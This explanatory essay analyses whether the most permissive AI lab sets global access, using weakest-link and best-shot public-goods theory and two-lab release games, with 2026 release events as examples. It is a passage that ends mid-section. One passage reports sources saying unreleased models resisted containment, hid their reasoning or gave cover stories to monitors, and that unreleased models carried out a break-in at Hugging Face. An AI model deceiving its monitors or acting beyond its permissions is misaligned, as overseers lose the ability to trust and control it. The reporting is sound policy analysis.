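# When AI labs set different release policies: does the most permissive lab decide what the world can use?

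## How labs release frontier models and why one lab's choice affects the rest

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. In late 2026, these include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. After training a model, a lab still has to decide who may use it, when, and with what safeguards. Its rules on these points are its release policy. These policies differ considerably between labs, so a capability that a cautious lab withholds may reach the public through a less cautious one.

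A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a lab can release or keep. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that determine a model's behaviour by adjusting how much it attends to different parts of its input. Training sets their values, at great expense, and the largest models have trillions of them. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else has to use it through someone who can, and release options differ mainly in who holds the file.

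### The range of release options

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) treats release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. Most of what frontier labs do falls at one of four points on that gradient.

| Release option | Who can use the model | Safeguards the lab still controls | Can the lab undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The lab's own staff | All of them | Yes; no outsider has access to lose |
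| Restricted access | Vetted people or organisations | Vetting, monitoring, and whatever filters it leaves on | Yes, by closing accounts |
| General access through a company's servers | Anyone who signs up, usually for a fee | Filters, monitoring, usage limits, bans | Yes, by switching the service off |
| Open weights | Anyone who can download and run the file, or rent it from a firm that does | Only what training built into the weights, which users can remove | No |

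A model that a lab uses only internally can still affect people who have no access to it, through what staff do with it and sometimes through what it does in testing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called "Model 2", apparently stronger than anything it sold. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps on its own) and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Unreleased models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models. An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's model, also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

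A lab can offer one set of weights under two release options at once. In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products built on the same underlying model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the general public, with a filter that passed questions on certain risky topics, such as cybersecurity, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the filter to err on the side of caution, accepting that it would catch some harmless requests, and put the rate at under 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

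The arrangement works because every question passes through machines that the company controls. Customers send text and get text back, and never touch the weights. Because it controls the machines, the company can also tighten a filter overnight, ban an account, or withdraw the model. Anthropic had to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*. Customers still keep whatever a withdrawn model has already written for them.

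### Open weights

When a lab releases a model with open weights, it publishes the file that contains them. Özcan and colleagues point out that "open source", a term people often use for such models, overstates what most labs share, because the training data and much of the code usually stay private. An outsider can run and alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

A business that uses an open model gets a capable system without paying to train one, and can keep sensitive data on its own machines. Researchers can look inside the model. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, reports that the public body AI Singapore worked with Alibaba on a model for South-East Asian languages, built on the company's open Qwen models. The project did not need approval from any closed lab,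 and no closed lab could have stopped it.

Anyone can download an open model, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $200,000 in early 2025. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would fill thirty-five H100s and leave no memory for the model to work in, though compression can lower that number. Hardware on this scale is out of reach for most individuals acting alone, but not for companies, governments or well-funded criminals. Cloud firms also rent out open models to customers who own no hardware.

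Once a lab publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls the safeguards. Even if the lab trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, a user with the weights can train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal, and add that users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. The lab also can't monitor use, because a model running on a private machine sends no record to anyone. Licences can still restrict use, but users may not comply. Meta's terms prohibited military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

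Open-weight models "come with no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, and the OECD's *AI openness* likewise concludes that developers effectively lose control over how a model is used once its weights are out. Suppose someone discovers, a month after release, that a model is unexpectedly good at something dangerous. A lab that hosts the model can add a filter the same day. A lab that published the weights can release a safer version, but existing copies of the old one will still work. Any precaution therefore has to come before publication, when the lab knows least about what people will do with the model. Open weights have a special place in the argument about release because a lab can widen restricted access later but cannot withdraw weights it has published.

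### How the labs' choices differ

Three events in November 2026 show how far apart the labs now stand.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that by 5 November Moonshot had put the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face for anyone to download. The model had been in the company's own apps for less than two weeks. Moonshot had also released the weights of its predecessor, Kimi K3, in July. Kimi K3 then ranked third in overall intelligence on tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind one closed model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. At about that time, Alibaba said it would release the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. China's industry ministry counts more than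 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one developer may download the same file many times, but there are still too many copies for anyone to recall.

On 9 November Anthropic released new versions of its paired models and kept separate access rules for each. All users can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but organisations that want Mythos for security work or biomedical research have to apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

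On 24 November, the news site Axios reported that some models might never be released. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Mills wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. The sources described the models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some researchers said that the most advanced ones hide their reasoning or give a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, perhaps letting outsiders benefit through narrower products in science or business, and some wanted training to stop.

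The sources are anonymous and describe opinions inside two companies, so the report is better evidence of a current dispute than of how dangerous any particular model is. Neither company announced that it would stop releasing models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

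Which lab is the most permissive depends on the model and the capability, and can change within months. In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, while Anthropic said its own most capable models needed no pause as long as the safeguards in its risk report were followed. Axios, in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), called this something of a reversal, since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. By 1 September OpenAI was planning to release Astra broadly, with the strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers.

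### Public goods, externalities and Nash equilibrium

Economists have a vocabulary for decisions whose effects spill over onto other people, and most of the debate about release borrows from it.

A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which it is impractical to exclude anyone. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement for every passer-by, including those who pay no local tax. Because people can enjoy a public good without contributing to it, voluntary contributions tend to provide too little of it. A public bad has the same two properties but does harm. When a town heats its houses with wood stoves, everyone breathes the smoke, including people who own no stove.

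An externality is an effect of a decision on people who had no part in making it and whose gains or losses the decider has no reason to consider. It can be unwelcome, like the noise of a neighbour practising the drums at midnight, or welcome, like the sight of a neighbour's well-kept front garden.

Releasing a powerful model produces both positive and negative externalities. Open weights are close to a public good, since copying a file does not use it up, and the developers who build on them pay the lab nothing. If the same weights help criminals break into hospital networks, the hospitals suffer harm from a release they never agreed to. A lab shows restraint when it delays, limits or safeguards a release it could make at once. Restraint contributes to a different public good, which is that a dangerous capability is not freely available. Everyone benefits from that protection, including rival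 labs that did nothing to provide it.

A lab that considers only its own interests can make a release decision that leaves the world worse off. Let *b* and *h* be the benefit and harm of a release to the lab, and *B* and *H* the benefit and harm to everyone else. The lab releases when *b* > *h*, but the world as a whole is better off only when *b* + *B* > *h* + *H*. Suppose a release has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 1 for the lab, and a benefit of 20 and a harm of 99 for everyone else. The lab releases the model because it gains 9 overall, while the world as a whole loses 70. If *B* were 200 instead, the world would gain 110, but the lab's calculation would be the same. Because the lab ignores *B* and *H*, it can release too little as well as too much. People who disagree about open weights are often disagreeing about the sizes of *B* and *H*.

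When there are several labs, each one's release affects what the others stand to gain or lose by releasing their own models. A lab that holds back may lose customers to one that does not. Earlier releases also affect how much harm a new one would add. The OECD recommends judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds relative to a stated baseline, and if a capability is already widely accessible, one more release of it may add little risk. Each lab therefore has to guess what its competitors will do when deciding what to release.

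Game theory is the study of decisions that depend on one another in this way. Such guessing can settle at a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player could do better by changing only their own. For example, if everyone else drives on the left, driving on the left is your best choice too, and the same holds for the right, so there are two equilibria. People may end up in the worse one. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, even though most of their cars were built for driving on the right. No driver could do better by switching sides alone, and it took a law to move the whole country over on a single morning.

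General restraint among AI labs might be an equilibrium, general release might be one, or both might be. The answer depends on what each lab stands to gain and on how the labs' separate efforts combine into the protection everyone receives, which economists describe with a formula called an aggregation rule.

Moonshot's November release is a small example of the difficulty. The company removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, so by this measure someone looking for the best free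 hacking tool would have downloaded DeepSeek's model instead.

Moonshot's uncut version was still somewhat better than its rival's model. But Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to open, and the next rival may fully match what the cautious lab held back. This raises the question of whether labs achieve anything by withholding what another lab releases.

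## Weakest-link, best-shot and summed public goods

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute to it. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983, corrected in 1985) compared this assumption with two alternatives, one in which the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone and one in which the largest does. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with the walls of a city. In the table, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the contributions of *n* people, and *X* is the amount that everyone receives.

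| Aggregation rule | Formula | City wall | *X* if people contribute 2, 3 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ | One wall, whose strength comes from everyone's work | 12 |
| Weakest-link | *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | One wall of uneven height, which attackers climb at its lowest point | 2 |
| Best-shot | *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | 7 |

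Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with Anarchia, a low-lying island where each resident builds a dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes over the lowest dike and floods everybody, so nobody gains by building higher than the neighbour with the lowest dike. Research can follow the best-shot rule. Arce and Sandler (2001) point out in *Transnational public goods* that the greatest research effort may achieve a breakthrough for everyone, which makes the other efforts redundant.

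### Why free riding should be smallest under the weakest-link rule

A resident of Anarchia who skimps on his dike lowers everyone's protection, including his own, and his neighbours can't make up for it. Under the summation rule, other people's work would still protect him.

Suppose the island has three identical residents. When the level of protection is *G*, one more unit gives each of them a gain of 10 − *G*, and the effort of providing it is a loss of 4 to whoever does the work. Under the summation rule, a resident who thinks only of himself stops contributing once his own gain falls to 4, at *G* = 6. But all three benefit from each unit, so the group would do best to continue until their combined gain, 3 × (10 − *G*), falls to 4, at a *G* of about 8.7.

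Under the weakest-link rule, one more unit of protection requires one more unit of work from each resident. The group's gain is again 3 × (10 − *G*), but its cost is now 12, so the best level for the group is 6. Each resident would also choose 6 if sure that the others would match it. Varian proves that, with identical people, the best equilibrium under the weakest-link rule is also the best outcome for the group, however many people there are. Under the summation rule, the ideal amount rises with the size of the group, but the equilibrium amount doesn't change.

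Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall is worst under the best-shot rule, where one person provides the good and the rest rely on it. In Varian's simpler model, the best-shot and summation rules do equally badly, because even under summation the person with the most to gain relative to his costs contributes everything. Both find the smallest shortfall under the weakest-link rule. That rule may also help explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival can depend on everyone doing their part.

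The result is less comforting when people want different amounts of protection. Hirshleifer's 1985 note corrected a diagram of two such people. Each matches the other's contribution up to a maximum that he would never exceed. The original diagram gave the curves the wrong shape, but the correction did not change the prediction that the two settle at the lower maximum. If one wants a dike of 4 metres and the other wants 6, they get 4. The efficient height is somewhere between the two, but the person who wants 4 would be worse off building that high.

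If AI labs differ in these ways, the lab that gains least from restraint relative to its cost will probably set the level of restraint for all. Varian also finds that when everyone benefits equally but costs differ, the average cost determines the level of protection that is best for the group, while the highest cost determines the level it gets. A larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs, so protection tends to fall as the group grows.

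In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks objects to the island example itself. A resident could build a dike around his whole plot, including the inland side. He would pay for a longer wall, but his safety would no longer depend on his neighbour's diligence. People exposed to a dangerous AI capability can also protect themselves. A hospital that hardens its own network, for example, is safer whatever the least careful lab releases. The weakest-link rule applies to the hospital only to the extent that it cannot protect itself.

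### The minimum-effort game

A standard game isolates what is peculiar to the weakest-link rule. Each of *n* players chooses an effort *x*ᵢ, and all choose at once. Player *i* then receives

payoff = *a* × (the smallest effort) − *b* × *x*ᵢ, with *a* > *b* > 0.

Here *a* is what each player gains when the smallest effort rises by one unit, and *b* is what a player loses for each unit of their own effort. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) made the game famous. An exercise in the textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) sets *a* = 4 and *b* = 2 and allows any effort from 0 to 1.

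A player's best reply is to match the lowest effort among the other players, *m*. If the player's own effort *x* is below *m*, it is the lowest of all, and the payoff is (*a* − *b*) × *x*. This rises with *x* because *a* is greater than *b*. If *x* is above *m*, the payoff is *a* × *m* − *b* × *x*, which falls with *x* because the extra effort is a burden to the player and protects nobody.

Every common level of effort is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If everyone chooses the same effort *e*, a player who does less loses more in protection than he saves in effort, and a player who does more wastes the excess. Unequal efforts are never an equilibrium, because anyone above the minimum could cut back without reducing protection.

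In each of these equilibria, every player receives (*a* − *b*) × *e*, so all the players prefer a higher common effort to a lower one. In the textbook's version, each player gets 2 if all choose 1, gets 1 if all choose one half, and gets nothing if all choose 0. Yet the equilibrium at 0 is as stable as the one at 1. If everyone else chooses 0, a player who tries to lead the group out of it by choosing 1 loses 2.

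The difficulty now is that players may not be confident that the others will choose high effort. Suppose a player must choose between an effort of 1 and an effort of 0, and believes with probability *p* that all the others will choose 1. Choosing 1 is better on average if 4*p* − 2 > 0, which means *p* must be above one half. In a two-player game, the other player need only be more likely than not to choose 1. With nine others who decide independently, each must be about 93% likely to choose 1, because a single low choice spoils the result.

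In *The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection*, Chen and Chen predict that a group that learns by trial and error will probably end up where a potential function is highest. This function is a single quantity that rises whenever any player changes his effort to his own advantage. For this game, it is *a* times the smallest effort minus *b* times the sum of all efforts. When everyone chooses *e*, it equals (*a* − *n* × *b*) × *e*, so it is highest at maximum effort if *b* is below *a*/*n* and at minimum effort if *b* is above *a*/*n*. Most experimental groups have moved in the predicted direction.

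High effort is an equilibrium whenever *a* > *b*, but players are likely to reach it only if *a* > *n* × *b*. With the textbook's numbers, *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, the second condition fails for three players because 4 is less than 3 × 2.

Players can do better when they move in turn. Varian considers two players, the second of whom sees what the first has done before choosing. The first player knows that the second will match his contribution, up to the most the second is willing to contribute, so he has no reason to settle for a bad equilibrium. Labs do watch one another's releases, so their situation is less bleak than if they chose simultaneously. But a lab that has held back can still release later, so its rivals never see the final move that Varian's model assumes.

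### Weaker-link goods

Arce and Sandler doubt that pure weakest-link goods are common. They argue that more often the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still add something, which they call the weaker-link rule. In pest control, for example, a farmer who sprays more than his neighbours still gets some benefit from the extra effort.

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a formula that covers the whole range. Economists call it the constant elasticity of substitution form, or CES:

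*X* = (*β*₁*x*₁^*ρ* + *β*₂*x*₂^*ρ* + … + *β*ₙ*x*ₙ^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The *β*s are the weights on each player's contribution, and *ρ* measures how well one player's contribution can replace another's. When *ρ* = 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As *ρ* falls below zero, the smallest contribution matters more, and as *ρ* approaches minus infinity, only the smallest counts. Values above 1 favour the largest contribution, and as *ρ* approaches infinity, the formula becomes the best-shot rule.

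Suppose two players contribute 1 and 4, each with a weight of one half. At *ρ* = 1 the result is their average, 2.5. At *ρ* = −1 it is 1.6, and at *ρ* = −10 it is about 1.07, close to the minimum. At *ρ* = −1, raising the smaller contribution from 1 to 2 increases the result from 1.6 to about 2.7, while raising the larger one from 4 to 5 increases it only to about 1.7.

Cornes and Hartley show that, on standard assumptions about preferences, the weaker-link game has just one equilibrium. As *ρ* goes to minus infinity, the game approaches the weakest-link game, and its equilibrium approaches one of that game's many equilibria. The one it approaches is usually a poor equilibrium rather than the best, and it gets worse as the number of players rises.

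In one of their examples, identical players divide their income between a public good and private spending, and each player's satisfaction is the product of the two. With an income of 12, everyone contributes 6 in the best weakest-link equilibrium. In the limit of the weaker-link equilibria, each player contributes 12/(*n* + 1), which is 4 for two players, 2 for five and 1 for eleven. Free riding returns because, when all contributions are equal and the formula is smooth, a player who contributes one more unit gives up a full unit of private spending but raises the public good by only about 1/*n* of a unit.

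Arce and Sandler find something similar in a game where two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If both contribute 2, each has a benefit of 8 and a net gain of 4. This outcome is unstable because either country could cut its contribution to 1, which lowers its benefit to 6.5 and its cost to 2, for a net gain of 4.5. In the only equilibria where neither country acts at random, one country contributes 1 unit and has a net gain of 1, while the other contributes nothing and has a net gain of 3. In a second version, where extra contributions lose their value more slowly, it is stable for both countries to contribute 0, 1 or 2 units each, but several unequal outcomes are also stable.

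The optimistic result about free riding therefore depends on the weakest-link rule holding almost exactly. If a cautious lab's restraint still does some good after another lab has released, the cautious lab has more influence than the pure rule allows, but other labs can benefit from its restraint without matching it.

There are other rules too. A slide presentation from UN DESA (2023), the United Nations' economic and social department, lists eight kinds of public goods, including threshold goods, which provide nothing until contributions reach a certain level.

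### When players do not know one another's costs

In the games so far, each player knows how much the others would lose by making an effort. A lab knows roughly how much revenue and investor patience it would lose by delaying a release six months, but it can only guess how much a rival would lose.

Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, study a weakest-link game in which each player knows their own cost per unit, *c*, but only the probability distribution of other players' costs. Contributing nothing is always an equilibrium. Even in the best equilibrium, all but the highest-cost type of player contribute less than they would want to if they could count on the others to match them. An extra unit costs *c* for certain, but it raises protection only if everyone else contributes at least as much. In well-behaved cases, a player therefore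 stops where the benefit of one more unit of protection equals *c*/*H*(*c*) instead of *c*, where *H*(*c*) is the probability that nobody else has a higher cost.

One of their examples shows how large the effect can be. When protection is at *G*, a further unit is worth 1 − *G*. Costs lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that a player's cost is below *c* is the square root of *c*. A player with a cost of 0.25 would like protection of 0.75, but contributes only 0.5 when there is one other player, whose cost is unknown. Average protection is one third, compared with one half if both costs were public. With a third player of the same kind, contributions drop to zero, though average protection would have been 0.4 with public costs. The example is harsh, since a player with the highest possible cost wants no protection, but it shows that uncertainty alone can prevent cooperation that all the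 players might have wanted.

Talking beforehand can repair the damage, depending on what the players can say. Barbieri and Malueg find that if players can state their exact costs, honesty is an equilibrium, and the players do as well as they would with full information. If they can report only whether their costs are likely to be high or low, honesty is not an equilibrium. AI labs' public statements look more like these high-or-low reports, since they tend to profess caution without saying what delay would cost.

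Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, add that everyone benefits when even one player's likely costs fall, and that transferring technology between players can bring large gains, although not in every case. A cautious lab that found a cheaper way to build safeguards might therefore gain more protection by sharing it with a less cautious rival than by tightening its own rules. For goods between weakest-link and best-shot, Barbieri (2017), in *Voluntary public good provision with private information using order statistics*, finds that making contributions harder to substitute can increase provision if the cost of extra effort rises fast enough.

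### The availability date

The rules apply to release once we decide what a lab contributes. Suppose lab *i* reaches a given capability in month *t*ᵢ and then waits *d*ᵢ months before making it widely usable, either through its own servers or as open weights. It releases in month *t*ᵢ + *d*ᵢ. The availability date, when the public can first use the capability from any lab, is the earliest of these release dates:

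availability date = min(*t*₁ + *d*₁, *t*₂ + *d*₂, …, *t*ₙ + *d*ₙ)

A lab that only ever uses a model internally has an infinite *d*ᵢ and drops out of the calculation. So does a lab that offers the model only to vetted customers, for as long as it keeps that restriction.

Consider three labs, A, B and C, which reach a capability in months 0, 4 and 7.

| | Reaches the capability | Release date with no delay | Release date if all wait 12 months | Wait needed to hold the date at month 12 |
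|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Month 0 | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 months |
| Lab B | Month 4 | Month 4 | Month 16 | 8 months |
| Lab C | Month 7 | Month 7 | Month 19 | 5 months |
| **Availability date** | | **Month 0** | **Month 12** | **Month 12** |

If no lab delays its release, the capability is available in month 0, and the later releases by B and C do not change that. If all three wait 12 months, it is available in month 12. But if C releases as soon as it can, the capability is available in month 7, even if A and B still wait 12 months.

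The last column shows a difference from the island, where each resident's contribution was simply the height of his dike. A lab contributes a release date, which depends on both when it reaches the capability and how long it then waits. Lab C can wait less than half as long as A without bringing the availability date forward, so the lab with the shortest delay is not necessarily the weak link. A rule requiring every lab to wait 12 months would impose a combined 11 months of delay on B and C that would not postpone the availability date. How far a single lab's delay postpones that date depends on how far behind the next lab is.

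The formula also treats the dates at which labs reach the capability as fixed. If rivals learn from A's release or build on its published weights, A's decision changes *t*₂ and *t*₃ as well as its own release date.

### Restraint and access

People who fear a release and people who want one both care about the date when the first lab releases. Those who want to keep a dangerous capability out of reach prefer a later date. For them, withholding is a weakest-link good, because the protection lasts only as long as every lab holds back.

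For someone who wants to use the capability, earlier is better. If a lab's contribution is how early it releases, so that month 4 counts for more than month 7, the largest contribution determines what everyone gets, and access is a best-shot good. AI Singapore, for example, needed only one company to publish a suitable model. The smallest of a set of dates equals the negative of the largest of their negatives, so the weakest-link and best-shot descriptions always give the same date for the capability's arrival.

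The two groups nevertheless face very different tasks. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) model a defender who has to hold every front against an attacker who needs to break through at only one. With enough fronts, the defender's expected gain falls to zero even when each front on its own favours defence, and sometimes the defender gives up without a fight. The comparison with labs is imperfect, since most labs that release a model are not attacking anyone. But people who want a capability withheld have to persuade or restrain every lab that can build it, while people who want it released need to persuade only one. Each new lab that catches up therefore makes the capability harder to withhold and easier to get released.

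This asymmetry follows from the formula alone, whatever the labs' motives. Hirshleifer's hopeful prediction about free riding also depends on the players' payoffs. In the minimum-effort game, a player who does less than the others saves some effort but loses more in protection, so he has no reason to do less. The game's payoffs don't include the customers a lab may win by releasing while its rivals wait.

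## Whether withholding a model is a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma

Those customers can give a lab a reason to withhold less than its rivals do, even though the weakest-link rule still applies. That rule does not determine what a lab gains by withholding less.

Withholding a model could be an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, each lab prefers to withhold if the others do too. The labs then have a coordination problem, because each needs enough confidence that the others will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab gains by releasing whatever the others do, so they all release and end up worse off than if they had all held back.

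### Weakest links and mutual restraint

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book on public goods that cross borders, the economist Scott Barrett gives weakest-link goods and mutual restraint separate chapters. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country's failure spoils the result for all. Mutual restraint means countries refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. In the book's summary table, which the research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduced, Barrett rates agreements of both kinds as hard to enforce, except those on weakest-link goods where countries only need to coordinate.

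A test ban also fails as soon as one country breaks it, so the weakest-link formula could apply to it. The incentives depend on what the last country gains by joining. Barrett worked through the example of smallpox in a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). In 1967 the disease still killed 1.5 to 2 million people a year. Eradicating it cost about $100 million more than controlling it, and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, partly because countries could stop vaccinating. The last country to eliminate smallpox at home has a very strong reason to finish, because doing so completes the eradication and gives it a share of those savings. Barrett concludes that coordination should have been enough, although some poor countries also needed outside help.

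Barrett explains that under the same aggregation rule, eradication would have been a prisoner's dilemma if a country did not find it worth eliminating the disease even after every other country had done so. The last lab still deciding whether to withhold a model may be in that position, because it would have the whole market to itself if it released the model.

Mutual restraint can also arise under other aggregation rules. Barrett's example in the 2006 chapter is the ban on chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The total emissions of all countries matter, but each country may prefer that the others ban the chemicals while it keeps using some.

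AI Impacts applied Barrett's categories to a future where governments lead development of superintelligent AI. It classified technical safety research as a best-shot good and refraining from seizing the benefits of AI as mutual restraint. As a precedent for successful restraint, it cited the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 even when nuclear powers fought countries without them.

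One objection is that restraint is a public good only if people want it. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) criticises him for treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, when it is unclear how many people have an informed opinion about them. The objection also applies to withholding AI models, which many users would count as a loss. But a lab can have its own reasons to fear a release, and whether these are strong enough to stop it from releasing a model depends on the payoffs.

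### A release game with two labs

Suppose two labs each have a model with the same dangerous capability and decide at the same time whether to release it. If either releases, each lab loses 5, perhaps because criminals attack both companies or the public turns against the industry. A second release does no further harm. If both release, each also gains 2 from sharing the market. If only one releases, it gains *P* instead, and the other lab loses a further 1 as its customers leave.

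| First lab's payoff | Rival withholds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **First lab withholds** | 0 | −6 |
| **First lab releases** | *P* − 5 | −3 |

If *P* = 4, a lab that releases alone ends up with −1. Withholding is better as long as the rival withholds too, so this is an assurance game, with one equilibrium where both withhold and another where both release. If *P* = 7, a lone releaser ends up with 2, which is better than 0. Releasing is now better whatever the rival does, so both labs release and get −3, although they would have got 0 if both had withheld. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it differs from the first case only in *P*, the value of having the market to oneself. The switch comes at *P* = 5, where that value equals the harm that the lab itself suffers. The amount of harm to everyone else does not affect the result.

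Even in the assurance game, a lab needs to be quite confident that its rival will withhold before withholding is the better choice. If it believes its rival will withhold with probability *p*, withholding is better on average when *p* is above 3/(8 − *P*). This threshold is 75% when *P* = 4 and about 97% when *P* = 4.9, so an assurance game can still end in release.

Once its rival has released, the second lab has the same incentive to release in both games. It suffers the harm of 5 either way, but releasing earns it 2 from the market and avoids a further loss of 1, so it does better by 3, whatever *P* is. A lab's decision to follow a competitor's release therefore doesn't show which game it was in. The lab might have been happy to wait for years if the competitor had waited too.

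Statements from people in the industry have the same ambiguity. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that by the end of July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, and wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it could also be an assurance game, since a lab that holds back alone does badly in both. The two games differ in what a lab would do if it were sure that its rivals were holding back, and the petition doesn't settle that.

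Labs may also have different values of *P*. If one has a *P* of 4 and the other a *P* of 7, the second releases whatever it expects the first to do, and the first does best to release too. Both get −3, even though the first lab prefers mutual restraint.

In the game so far, the labs move at the same time, but a rival that already has a similar model can answer a release quickly. Suppose a lab earns *P* = 7 if it is alone for a whole year, but the rival follows partway through. If the first lab is alone for a fraction *f* of the year and shares the market for the rest, its payoff is 7*f* + 2(1 − *f*) − 5, or 5*f* − 3. Releasing first is better than waiting only if *f* is above 0.6, which is a little over seven months. A lab that expects its rival to follow within weeks would do better to wait, even at a *P* that makes the simultaneous game a prisoner's dilemma. A long lead makes releasing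 first more tempting, as does any secrecy that keeps the rival from preparing.

Better information about the rival's intentions can solve the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma it may backfire, because a lab that is certain of its rival's restraint gains 2 by releasing. To solve the dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs. With *P* = 7, a penalty of between 2 and 3 on any lab that releases would turn the dilemma into an assurance game, and a penalty above 3 would make withholding the best choice whatever the rival did. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, similarly imposed trade sanctions on countries that refused to comply, once enough others had signed. Anomaly credits the sanctions with solving both the free-rider problem and the assurance problem, but adds that cheap substitutes for the chemicals existed, so countries had little to gain by defecting.

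### When nobody knows where the danger begins

This game assumes that both labs know how much harm a release will do, which real labs don't. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows that one kind of uncertainty can turn a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

He starts from an experiment by Milinski and colleagues, in which six players each received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, each player had a 90% chance of losing everything. Each player keeps €20 if all six pay €2 a round, and €4 on average if nobody pays. Both outcomes are equilibria, and everyone prefers the first, yet only half of the ten groups reached the target.

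Barrett attributes the failures to a rule against communicating. He argues that a treaty would have made success easy because no player would gain by leaving it. If one player left, the other five would do best to cut their combined payment to €84. The player who left would then have to pay the missing €36 to avoid catastrophe, and would keep €4 instead of €20.

This works because everyone knows that the target is €120. If the players are unsure where the threshold lies, a player who makes slightly less effort no longer makes disaster certain, but raises its probability slightly for everyone and keeps all of the saving. In Barrett's model, coordination then normally collapses and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect. In experiments described in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, Barrett and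 Dannenberg also found that cooperation was unlikely when people did not know the threshold.

Barrett's reasoning about greenhouse gases plausibly carries over to AI. If all labs knew that any model beyond a certain capability would cause a disaster that ruined them too, they would only need to coordinate on staying below that threshold. But nobody can yet say where that threshold would be, so a lab considering its next release weighs revenue it keeps against a small increase in an uncertain risk that everyone shares.

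### Risk that depends on the most advanced firm

In two economic models from autumn 2026, restraint is a decision that firms make over time. Both models are about how fast labs develop AI, so any conclusions about release are inferences.

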